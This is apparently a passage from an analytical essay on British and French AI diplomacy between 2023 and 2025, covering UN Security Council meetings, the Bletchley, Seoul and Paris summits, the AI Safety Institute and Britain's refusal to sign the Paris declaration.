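| Loss of human control | A hint | No | Yes |
| Strategic stability and deterrence | No | Yes | No |
| AI in armed conflict | Yes | Yes, on lethal decisions | No |
| Hijacking of AI systems | Yes | Only a call to protect critical systems | No |
| Bias and privacy | No | Privacy, as a principle | Yes |

The Council's July meeting in New York and the Bletchley summit both covered biological misuse, cyberattacks and disinformation. Loss of control, at most hinted at in July, became one of the main subjects at Bletchley. The summit dropped deterrence, armed conflict, weapons of mass destruction and harm to UN missions, which were the risks closest to the Council's own work.

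The change is smaller in the summit's discussions than in its text. At one round table, summarised by the UK government (2023), participants thought GPT-4 and similar systems made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. But officials had framed misuse mainly as a danger from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. Cleverly had told the Council that states might also use AI to seek weapons of mass destruction, which would have been harder for governments to discuss together.

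The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that military AI was "not the main subject of discussion on either day". Britain and other countries instead welcomed the Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea had held in February 2023. They did not refer to the Security Council, although Britain had raised military AI there less than four months earlier.

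The Labour MP Darren Jones had expected the summit to leave out military AI. In August, in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), he wrote that China ought to attend but that its presence would take the military aspect off the agenda. He saw little hope of global agreement on military AI anyway, because UN talks on autonomous weapons had stalled, and he said Britain had blocked them at times. So the omission may reflect British reluctance as well as tact towards China. Military AI did not return to the Council for the time being either.

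### Why Britain wanted a small summit

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, gave the fullest defence of the British approach at the UN. Most of his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2023 was about AI, and he said far more about the summit than Cleverly had in the Council. His main concern was speed. Dowden (2023) argued in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly* that governments usually regulate a technology after it has spread, but that this time they had to write the rules while companies were still developing it. He added that even a yearly meeting would not be enough.

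Dowden also argued that technology companies often had as much influence over AI as countries did, and that this required "a new form of multilateralism". Only states can be members of the UN, but a summit could include the companies in talks with governments. He wanted governments to test the companies' models so that the companies would not "mark their own homework".

Dowden did not reject the UN, and he admitted that governments might not yet know the right forum for these decisions. Clifford was more direct, telling the MPs that Britain was fully engaged with the UN's new advisory body but concerned about relying on it for the next summit because "these things traditionally take a long time".

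He was mostly right about this. Guterres promised preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023, which was quick, but they were about how to govern AI. The General Assembly did not set up a scientific panel until August 2025, more than a year after the British report first appeared.

Critics thought the summit's speed made it less legitimate. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) describes a large open letter that the campaign group organised with the Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of trade unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, told the official Emran Mian at the committee hearing that some organisations had felt left out. Mian thought the press had exaggerated the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about extreme ones. He said the government had published a list of the civil society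 groups that attended, and that they did not all belong to one camp.

Other critics questioned how international the summit was. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* accused the United States of using it to advertise a domestic agenda, because Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American safety institute in her opening remarks. Britain also announced new supercomputers halfway through the summit.

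Clifford answered that the 28 countries included most of the world's population and economic output. That is true, but China and India account for much of the population, and the figure would not satisfy a small state with a General Assembly vote but no invitation to Bletchley. An academic quoted by the University of Oxford (2023) argued that the alternative to the summit was "nothing at all", rather than a better event. This leaves out the UN advisory body and the G7's work, although neither had brought companies and governments together to agree on testing.

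The legitimacy objection seems strongest on the choice of risks. Governments absent from the summit could not argue there that inequality or job losses should be treated as seriously as loss of control, yet the Declaration would influence later meetings. The objection is weaker on testing, because the companies developing frontier models operated in only a few countries, and those countries' governments would have to carry out the tests.

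### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It grew out of a taskforce that the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth had chaired for about six months. Mian told MPs that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding it at this level until the end of the decade.

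The government had two main reasons for testing the models itself. Companies under commercial pressure might rush their own tests, and they did not know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. The state had that information but wanted to keep it secret.

The institute had no legal power to demand access. Three leading companies had agreed before the summit to provide it, and nine accepted testing for extreme risks at Sunak's session. Clifford said the arrangement covered access in the form the public would have, but not the full model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves). He conceded that a company could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

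In June Sunak had wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. The institute was more modest, a national body with no authority over other countries, but Britain could set it up without their votes. Dowden had told the General Assembly that Britain wanted its taskforce to become permanent and to have "an international offer", neither of which required the UN. The United States started its own institute, and in November 2024 launched an international network of such institutes.

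### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support what Britain called a "State of the Science" report, later named the International AI Safety Report. Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. Each country could nominate experts without major commercial interests, and a small secretariat in the British technology department would put the text together. The report would summarise existing research and identify priorities for more, but would not make policy recommendations. China took part in the session where ministers agreed the plan.

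Clifford said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea, though he was careful not to push the comparison too far. Guterres had named the same panel in the Council in July as one of three possible models for a new UN entity, and Britain had not replied to him then. Four months later, Britain had started something like the scientific part of that entity outside the UN, with a chair it had chosen and staff in its own civil service.

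This is better evidence of competition with the UN as a whole than with the Security Council, which nobody had formally asked to produce such a report. The competition was mild, since Bengio already sat on the Secretary-General's scientific advisory board and the ministers wanted countries outside the summit to use his work too. But Britain chose the chair and the secretariat, which gave it more influence over the report than it could have had over a UN panel.

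### Seoul

Clifford counted the agreement to hold two more summits among Bletchley's main achievements. The next would come six months later because companies expected to release much more powerful models in 2024. An interim version of Bengio's report appeared days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, which Britain co-chaired.

MPs had asked Clifford whether the later summits would keep to safety. He said Britain had proposed them on that basis, but the decision was up to the hosts. In Seoul, companies continued the work begun at Bletchley by promising to write safety frameworks, but the agenda now went beyond safety. According to techUK, a British industry association, the summit's themes were safety, innovation and inclusivity.

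The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warned after Bletchley that the high point of British influence on AI "may already have passed". It expected other countries to take over quickly and thought Britain should aim to be a useful participant. The AI Safety Institute and the AI safety report gave Britain continuing work in the summit series, though it could no longer set the agenda as host.

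### A Swiss statement in the Council

Switzerland, an elected member, convened the Security Council's next formal meeting related to AI during its presidency. The meeting, on 21 October 2024, was a briefing on how scientific developments might affect peace and security. The Council also adopted a Swiss-drafted presidential statement, S/PRST/2024/6, in which it promised to consider scientific advances more systematically.

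Earlier Council texts on new technology had mostly concerned how peacekeepers could use it, according to Security Council Report. The Swiss statement concerned future developments that might themselves threaten peace. It covered science in general, created no body and set no rules for AI. That may be why Russia joined the consensus, although it does not think the Council should deal with AI as a subject.

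Switzerland had prepared for this over several months. It held an informal Arria-formula meeting on science in May 2024 and worked with the Geneva organisation DiploFoundation on an AI tool to analyse records of ten Council meetings. Britain had suggested in its July 2023 concept note that the Council take account of AI in its mandates and resolutions, but Switzerland got the Council to adopt a text along similar lines.

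Britain held the presidency the following month, its first since July 2023. It could have used a meeting to report on Bletchley, Seoul and Bengio's findings. Security Council Report's list of the Council's technology discussions shows no AI meeting that November. The next AI meeting came in December, under the American presidency.

### The American meeting of December 2024

Blinken chaired the meeting on 19 December. His diplomats' concept note covered conflicting rules, digital divides and the risks of military AI. The UN Security Council's record, *9821st meeting* (2024), shows that he spent much of his speech on American achievements, including company commitments, a General Assembly resolution and guidelines for military AI that nearly sixty governments had accepted. He had a month left in office, so the meeting was partly a chance to sum up the Biden administration's record.

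He also proposed a larger role for the Council than Britain ever had. He said its members should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, replied that AI was a global issue and the Council was the wrong place for it. Nebenzia supported a coordinating role for the UN as a counterweight to "non-inclusive formats" and "ad hoc coalitions", terms that could describe the AI summits.

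James Kariuki, the deputy ambassador who had explained the British programme in 2023, spoke for Britain. His speech, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, mentions the summits in half a sentence. He said that international collaboration had made significant progress, "including the UN Global Digital Compact, and the UK-initiated AI Summit series". The Compact, which all UN members had adopted that September, promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Kariuki presented the Compact and the summits as parts of the same effort, and credited Britain with starting the summits.

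In the rest of the speech, Britain welcomed the REAIM summits, the American guidelines and a General Assembly resolution on military AI. At the request of the UN's Department of Peace Operations, it was writing a paper on how peacekeepers could use AI. It had also signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights and given £58 million to responsible AI research labs in six African countries.

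Kariuki devoted one sentence to AI's risks, saying they "could escalate conflicts and cause harm". He did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation or loss of control. He also left out the AI Safety Institute and Bengio's report, Britain's two most lasting contributions to the summits. He did not respond to Blinken's proposal that the Council help enforce norms.

Kariuki did mention one product of Bletchley to the Council, though he did not identify it as such. The African labs belonged to AI for Development, a collaboration originally worth £80 million that Britain had announced at the summit with Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation. He presented it as British help for poorer countries and a contribution to peace.

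### Why the emphasis changed

The change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024 does not easily explain why Britain would avoid discussing frontier risks in New York. Labour's election manifesto had gone further than Sunak by promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

The wording of the speech also suggests continuity. Kariuki ended by saying that governments must "seize the opportunities and grasp the challenges of AI", including those for peace and security, "decisively and optimistically". Cleverly had used almost the same sentence in July 2023. British diplomats evidently worked from his speech, keeping the ending but dropping the references to deterrence and weapons of mass destruction. The interest in peacekeeping was not new either, since the 2023 concept note had discussed it at length.

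The American choice of subject explains more. The concept note had asked about digital divides and military AI, and Kariuki spoke about both. African members held three of the Council's seats, which may have made the research labs a natural example. But the Americans had also asked how to identify and mitigate AI's risks, so Kariuki could have discussed frontier AI and stayed on the subject. Hwang, the representative of South Korea, which hosted the second summit, did so straight after him. He warned that AI could help spread weapons of mass destruction, described the Seoul summit and its declaration, and ended with the danger of AI "being out of human control".

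Britain's position had changed too. In 2023 its Foreign Secretary chaired a Council meeting four months before Britain hosted a summit. In 2024 its deputy ambassador, Kariuki, spoke at an American event less than two months before the next summit, in Paris. He did not mention the Paris summit, which France's representative described to the Council three speakers later.

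## France's Council statements and the Paris summit of 2025

At the Council's first AI meeting, in July 2023, France's ambassador did not mention the summit Britain was planning. Seventeen months later, another French diplomat described to the Council a summit that France was about to host. France had more to promote by then, but it had been trying to build its own international AI institutions since 2018.

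### The Global Partnership on AI

In June 2018 President Emmanuel Macron and Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced plans for an international panel on AI. According to CIFAR's *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018), a working group would recommend how to form it, and the two leaders would invite other countries to join. Trudeau later said that the G7 would set up the panel on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which later also inspired Bengio's report.

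WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported in January 2020 that the United States, under the first Trump administration, was the only G7 member still refusing to join the body. The White House considered it unnecessary bureaucracy and feared it would make AI development too cautious. WIRED also reported that France had kept the project going during its G7 presidency in 2019, and that its digital affairs minister, Cédric O, raised it in Washington. The United States agreed to join in May 2020, citing the threat from China, according to Bloomberg's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact*.

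The result was the Global Partnership on AI, which started in June 2020 with fourteen countries and the European Union as founders. Britain was one of them, but China, Russia and every African country were missing. In their joint statement (Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, 2020), the founders appealed to "shared democratic values". Their experts would study responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercial uses. The OECD hosted the secretariat in Paris, and the partnership had one expert centre in Paris and another in Montréal. The launch announcement, republished in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, credited two years of work by French digital diplomacy and its Canadian partners.

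The partnership could make recommendations but not rules. It was more like an AI summit than a UN body, because it began with a small group of chosen members and brought in experts from companies. It also gave France an international AI office in Paris, and Sunak later wanted one for London.

### The plan for a World AI Organization

By March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission thought France should go much further. *Our AI* (2024), the commission's summary of its report to the government, proposed that a "coalition of like-minded countries" set up a World AI Organization.

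The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI, most of which involved France. These initiatives produced analysis, declarations and recommendations but nothing binding, and the commission thought none had the resources or legitimacy to govern AI worldwide. It proposed a new organisation, established by treaty, that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, assess the state of research, and choose the direction of some projects in the public interest. The commission estimated that this diplomatic effort would cost France €300 million over five years.

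States and intergovernmental organisations would have only half the seats, with the rest going to individuals from research, companies, public-interest bodies and local territories. The commission thought a purely intergovernmental body would be incomplete because large private companies were doing much of the work on AI and spreading it around the world. At the General Assembly, Dowden had made a similar argument for the British summit.

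The commission also rejected the arrangement in air transport, where states make rules through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and airlines set standards through their own association. It thought a few big AI companies would have too much influence in an equivalent association. Guterres had suggested the aviation agency to the Security Council as a possible model.

Governments were to lay the foundations for the new body at the summit that France would host in late 2024 or early 2025, and the commission argued that France should bid for the headquarters. If they had, a summit would have created a permanent rival to any UN agency for AI. The Security Council would have lost little, because it was not writing standards for AI. The commission's chapter on international governance does not mention the Council.

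But this was advice, not government policy. A parliamentary report published by the French Senate analysed about ten such projects for the world governance of AI. Macron's own commitments were looser. In September 2024 he and Trudeau agreed to coordinate the French summit with Canada's coming G7 presidency, according to the Government of Canada (2024).

### Two speeches in New York

According to the UN Security Council's record, the French ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, began his July 2023 speech by saying that AI could make peacekeepers safer, help them protect civilians and involve the public in resolving conflicts. He then warned that AI would help people carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks and that AI systems were themselves vulnerable to attack. He wanted the expert group in Geneva to continue its work on autonomous weapons.

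He was most concerned about disinformation. Generative AI made it easy to send huge numbers of false messages tailored to each recipient. He cited campaigns in the Central African Republic and Mali, and others accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine. France had withdrawn its troops from both African countries in 2022, after their governments turned to Russia, so he was raising a French grievance as well as a matter for the Council.

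De Rivière called the United Nations as a whole an "irreplaceable framework", but he asked for nothing from the Security Council. He welcomed Guterres's New Agenda for Peace, a policy paper, and the Summit of the Future, a meeting of all UN members planned for 2024, where he expected governments to draw up "the standards of tomorrow". He also praised the Global Partnership on AI, which Cleverly had included in his list of bodies to build on, but he did not mention the British summit. The omission may not mean much in a short speech, though it hardly helped Britain promote its event.

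Jay Dharmadhikari, who spoke for France at the American meeting on 19 December 2024, announced the Paris summit. He spoke straight after Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, had criticised "ad hoc coalitions". Dharmadhikari was mainly worried about fragmentation, saying that the growing number of initiatives to regulate AI could lead to competition between rival sets of rules. France therefore wanted inclusive international governance, with a role for companies, researchers and civil society. He said that the Global Digital Compact, adopted that September, addressed the same concerns.

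He presented the Paris summit as a way to pursue these aims. According to the UN Security Council's record, one of the summit's main goals was to contribute to "a common framework for AI governance". It would also address AI's environmental impact and the concentration of the AI market. When he discussed threats to peace, he said that AI was helping people spread disinformation and find weaknesses in computer systems, and that the summit would be an opportunity to identify "concrete solutions".

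Dharmadhikari promoted the Paris summit to the Council much more fully than either Cleverly or Kariuki had promoted a summit there. He did not mention Bletchley or Seoul, and Kariuki had not mentioned Paris that morning. Each government advertised its own event, so the two speeches can hardly be called joint support for the summit series.

The French argument also contained some tension, because France had helped create many of the initiatives that it now feared would produce rival rules, and the summit was another. Ifri (2025), a French institute of international relations, attributes the state of AI governance to the ambitions of many players with often conflicting interests. The Paris summit could reduce this fragmentation only if its results fed into something larger.

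Dharmadhikari made two modest requests of the Council. He asked it to consider AI in its work on peacekeeping and to explore how the technology could help monitor sanctions. Britain's 2023 concept note had contained similar ideas, and neither task would duplicate the work of a summit. For military AI, he looked to the General Assembly, where France had co-sponsored the resolution by the Netherlands and South Korea, and to the expert group in Geneva. He did not respond to Blinken's suggestion that the Council help enforce norms on AI.

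China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that a handful of countries should not decide how the world governs AI. He wanted the UN to become "the main channel" for AI governance. A summit host that wanted China to sign would have to take that into account.

### The governance working group

When Dharmadhikari promised to contribute to a common framework, a working group had already been discussing one for months. Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs, and Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's technology ministry, chaired the group. They report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations over seven months.

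The chairs first set out what AI governance needed to cover. They took "governance" to include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards as well as regulation. The group started from established principles such as transparency, accountability and safety, then added newer concerns, including linguistic diversity, market structure and access to computing and other resources. The chairs also named military use among the issues that AI raised, but the summit's main statement left it out.

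The group had more trouble with the question Dharmadhikari had put to the Council, of how to stop separate sets of rules from diverging. Singh and Verdier call the group's discussions on making standards and policies work together important "albeit inconclusive". They thought governments should design a system of AI governance, but admitted the group had not properly debated this.

The group also compiled the *AI Governance Framework*, a review of existing initiatives based on what the organisations behind them reported about their own work. It felt it had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those reports, so it did not publish the review, but gave it to its members, the organisations concerned and the diplomats implementing the Global Digital Compact. The review fell far short of the framework Dharmadhikari had described, and even further short of a World AI Organization with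 a treaty.

Still, the chairs had said from the outset that the group should produce material for later work, "notably within the UN", and they passed that material on. This is evidence that French officials wanted the summit to support UN governance. But the support went to the General Assembly's process, in which the Security Council had no part.

### What the Paris statement contained

Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries, compared with 28 at Bletchley. The main text was the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

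Accounts differ on how many countries signed the summit statement. The French presidency counted 61, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). The list issued with the statement numbers 58 states, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57. They include all 27 members of the European Union and seven African countries, up from three at Bletchley. The United Nations, UNESCO, the African Union Commission and the Global Partnership on AI also signed, along with a few private bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face.

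France and China were the only permanent members of the Security Council to sign in Paris. Denmark, Greece, Slovenia and South Korea also signed, making six of the Council's fifteen members at the time. Every permanent member except Russia had supported the Bletchley Declaration, although France attracted twice as many countries overall as Britain had.

The signatories were far more attentive to the UN than those at Bletchley. They acknowledged the General Assembly's resolutions on AI, the Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, but did not mention the Security Council. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start the scientific panel and Global Dialogue promised in the Compact, and to avoid duplicating existing work. It mattered that they did so at a summit, because the UN panel might do much the same work as Bengio's report, a product of the summits.

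A late change to the summit's statement shows how little the participants had agreed on governance itself. In the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, which was the working group's main task. The final version left out the mapping, and participants only took note of discussions in other forums.

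Some of the practical results were closer to what the French commission had suggested a year earlier. It had proposed an international fund of €500 million a year for public-interest AI. In Paris, nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support public-interest projects with data, computing and finance. The commission had also wanted an international study of AI and employment, and the signatories supported a network of observatories on the subject. They also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and said this was the first summit to discuss AI and energy.

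The statement contains little about two of the threats that Dharmadhikari had raised in the Council. The signatories promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" but named no specific measures. They did not mention cyberattacks, although some governments, including Britain's, signed a separate agreement on cybersecurity at the summit.

In the three-sentence paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They did not mention biological weapons, loss of human control or Bengio's report, although the report's first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier. The last days of negotiation did not change the paragraph, which is identical in the draft of 7 February.

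### Guterres and the weapons declaration

Guterres spoke in Paris, as he had at Bletchley. In *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, he argued that a few companies and countries controlled AI while most developing nations were "left out in the cold". He urged governments to create the UN scientific panel without delay. The Global Dialogue would then give every country a voice in AI governance and help align the work of different bodies.

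He was more positive about the summit than he had been at Bletchley. He said the UN complemented forums such as the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and that the summit's discussions would enrich the Global Dialogue. He had reason to be pleased, because the signatories had endorsed both of the UN bodies he wanted.

Guterres did not mention the Security Council in Paris either, and he did not mention autonomous weapons. Less than two months earlier, he had told the Council that governments must agree on new prohibitions and restrictions on such weapons by 2026.

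The main Paris statement made a similar division explicit in a footnote to its title, which limited the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with earlier summits. The statement didn't keep entirely to civil uses, because the signatories also wanted a discussion of governance to include respect for humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

But France's summit did cover military AI. According to *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, an article from the Dutch security think tank HCSS, the summit included a panel on military AI and produced a separate Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems. The declaration's title closely matches Dharmadhikari's statement to the Council in December that human beings must always be responsible for the decision to use force.

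SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies conflict and arms control, notes that policymakers had traditionally approached military AI through autonomous weapons, but since 2023 had paid more attention to military AI more broadly. At Bletchley, Britain had left military AI to the Dutch and South Korean summits. France used its own summit to produce a text on weapons and did not ask the Security Council for one.

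This weakens the idea that France thought military AI belonged in the Council and civil AI at the summits. French diplomats used a footnote and a second document to separate the two subjects within a single event. A country that disliked one text could still sign the other. Nor did China's presence force the French to avoid the subject of weapons altogether, although Darren Jones had expected it to have that effect at Bletchley. The arrangement left the Council with the narrower tasks Dharmadhikari had suggested, in peacekeeping and sanctions.

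### Britain's refusal to sign

Britain founded the summit series but did not sign the Paris statement. On 11 February a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that discussions were continuing and that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill also reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* that the French presidency thought more countries might still sign.

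The British government agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

In July 2025 Lord Effingham asked in the House of Lords about the refusal. Baroness Twycross, a minister in the culture department, replied in a letter that repeated both reasons almost word for word (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and still planned to introduce AI legislation. Neither she nor the spokesperson said what wording Britain would have accepted.

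Britain's complaint about governance described the Paris statement fairly. The signatories had listed other people's initiatives, promised to coordinate them and removed the sentence on mapping. But Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was just as vague about other institutions. Britain may have had a clearer plan for global governance by February 2025, but it had not presented one to the Council two months earlier.

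Britain's second reason is more convincing, because the Paris statement, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, contains nothing about biological misuse or cyberattacks. A government that cared about these dangers could reasonably see Paris as a step back. But the objection is somewhat inconsistent with Britain's conduct at the Security Council. The Council was an obvious place to raise hard questions about national security, and Kariuki's statement there in December had included one sentence on AI's risks.

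Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to tell exactly what the British government disagreed with in the statement. Many observers suspected that the United States had influenced the government's position.

The United States also refused to sign and did not immediately explain why. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and wanted growth to come before safety. American officials had also reportedly questioned the statement's wording, including its references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025).

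Britain had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Donald Trump's new administration. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. UKAI, a trade association for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities "to work closely with our US partners". A Downing Street spokesperson said "This isn't about the US" and that the issue was the balance between opportunity and security.

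Two facts support the denial. Britain's published reasons were nearly the opposite of Vance's. The Law Gazette observed that Britain seemed to find the statement too weak, while Vance objected to excessive regulation. Britain also signed the agreement on sustainability, one of the words that Americans reportedly disliked. A government intent on pleasing Washington might have avoided that agreement too, although it was less prominent and would have attracted less attention there.

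The law firm Pinsent Masons explained the refusal differently, as mostly a signal to markets and trade partners. It pointed out that British policy had changed little. The government had recently introduced a code of practice on AI cybersecurity and still promised binding rules for the most powerful systems. UKAI's reaction suggests that at least some businesses understood the signal. Its chief executive had questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy.

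These explanations are compatible. The statement contained little on the security risks that interested Britain most, and signing it would have done some harm to Britain's relations with Washington and industry. Vague wording on governance alone seems less likely to have stopped Britain from signing a text it mostly agreed with.

The refusal hurt Britain too, leaving it outside the widest coalition an AI summit had yet assembled. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told the BBC that Britain risked undercutting its credibility as a leader on safe AI.

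### From safety to security

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

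The new name fits Britain's stated reason for not signing, because it put national security at the centre of British policy. Twycross's letter in July refers to "AI security" and never to "AI safety". But the change also suited the US government. Vance had said in Paris that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", and a British testing body that worked on bias and free speech could easily have offended his government. The renaming therefore does not settle why Britain refused to sign.

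The change was probably smaller for the institute's scientists than it sounded. Biological and cyber threats had been a main reason for setting up the institute, and it kept working on them. Britain could continue this work whatever the next summit host put on the agenda.

### Did Paris neglect frontier risks?

Many people who had welcomed Bletchley were disappointed with Paris. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about the security risks of advanced AI. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* used the same phrase about governance. The statement largely supports the complaint about risk, since it no longer mentioned loss of control, a main subject at Bletchley.

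France had never fully shared Britain's priorities. The French commission complained in 2024 that arguments about existential risk had prevailed at what it called the "London summit", while France had tried to also draw attention to AI's benefits. It dismissed "horror scenarios" and said that today's AI systems would not lead to the end of humanity. It was more worried about disinformation, cyberattacks and the concentration of the technology in a few companies or countries. French diplomats raised the same subjects in the Security Council.

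In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French organisers announced "a shift from science fiction to reality". They had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and reported that people around the world wanted to have a say in the design and governance of AI rather than be passive consumers of it. They considered access to AI a matter of inclusion, and planned to show fifty projects that used it for sustainable development.

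This is a good answer to those who had criticised Bletchley for its narrow guest list. Governments that had been absent in 2023 could now put jobs, energy and inequality on a summit's agenda, and many of them signed the result. But the answer doesn't explain why the safety paragraph had to contain so little. A wider agenda still left room for a sentence on biological weapons or a reference to Bengio's report, which France and the other governments at Bletchley had supported. The commission's remark about today's systems also doesn't address the part of the British argument that concerned models companies had yet to build.

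The same disagreement had surfaced in the Security Council in December. Yann LeCun, the French-born scientist whom the Americans had invited to speak, said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. South Korea's ambassador feared a loss of human control. Dharmadhikari sided with neither, and mentioned disinformation and cyberattacks but not the more extreme dangers.

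France also had a commercial interest in a more optimistic summit. Its commission noted that two French companies appeared in a ranking of the twelve developers with the most accurate foundation models. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs lists promoting French expertise abroad and "norms favourable to our players" among the priorities of its economic diplomacy on AI. Although Britain wanted to attract AI companies too, this interest helps to explain why French officials had little wish to host another summit about catastrophic risks.

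Macron tried to keep both business and the advocates of regulation on his side. In his closing speech, after Vance had left, he said that he also favoured cutting red tape, but that people would not trust AI without rules, according to the German broadcaster DW. Trudeau, whose country was France's partner in the Global Partnership on AI, came to Paris and signed for Canada. *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the Swiss technology and peace foundation ICT4Peace, called the summit a bold French initiative, but observed that Trudeau avoided governance problems and spoke mostly about Canada's attractions for AI businesses.

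## The Council's two AI meetings of 2025

France took over the Security Council presidency on 1 April 2025, seven weeks after the Paris summit. Three days later, Council members discussed AI at an informal meeting in a conference room. Greece proposed the meeting, and France helped organise it.

### An informal meeting during France's presidency

The meeting on 4 April was an Arria-formula meeting, so it could not produce a decision. Greece organised it with France and South Korea, and Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands co-sponsored it, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Greek ambassador chaired it and a Greek official gave the first briefing. In the United Nations transcript, France's deputy ambassador describes France's role modestly, welcoming the Greek initiative, "with which France is associated".

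As president, France could have held a formal meeting instead. Its presidency fell between Denmark's and Greece's, in what the French Foreign Ministry's *United Nations* (2025) called a "European trimester", so a formal session on AI would have had a friendly chair in any of the three months. Russia might have objected to the agenda but could not have vetoed it, and Security Council Report noted that most members who spoke on 4 April wanted the Council to continue working on AI.

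The organisers' concept note gave no reason for choosing an Arria-formula meeting. One attraction was probably that such meetings are easy to call. In the same month, Russia called one on Ukraine, Sierra Leone one on small arms and China one on "bullying practices" (Security Council Report's *Status Update since our April Forecast* (2025)). The format also let non-members and civil society groups attend, but an open debate would also have let other governments speak and would have left an official record.

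The simplest explanation is that France had other priorities. Jérôme Bonnafont, who had become its ambassador two weeks earlier, presented the month's programme to reporters. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for April* records him discussing peacekeeping, refugees, Ukraine, the Middle East, Haiti and several African wars, but not AI. The Council held 22 formal meetings that month, according to the United Nations' *April 2025 at a Glance* (2025). France's foreign minister came to chair the one on the Middle East.

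France's presidency of the Council began soon after the Paris summit, while the summit's weapons declaration still needed signatures. None of the presidency's 22 meetings was devoted to AI, so French officials probably did not think the Council was important to the summit's follow-up.

### The question about existing initiatives

The organisers, Greece, France and the Republic of Korea, did connect the meeting to the summits. Their concept note, *Harnessing safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI for the maintenance of international peace* (2025), listed Bletchley, Seoul and Paris among the initiatives that the UN could build on, and summarised both the main Paris statement and the declaration on weapons. Britain had left its own summit out of its 2023 concept note. The 2025 note is stronger evidence of support than a sentence in a speech, although Greece seems to have drafted it, as Russia's delegate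 attributed it to "our Greek colleagues".

The organisers asked what practical responses the UN, including the Security Council, could make to such initiatives. They were interested in regulation, non-proliferation and the "diversion" of military AI. In arms control, diversion means weapons or technology reaching someone the supplier didn't intend, such as a militia getting an army's drones.

This could have led the Council to discuss what it might do about dangerous AI systems that spread, but the three guiding questions at the end of the note were softer. They were about how existing initiatives helped peace, how the UN could use AI responsibly, and how to deal with cyberattacks, hate speech and disinformation aimed at peace operations. Most speakers answered those questions and did not discuss diversion.

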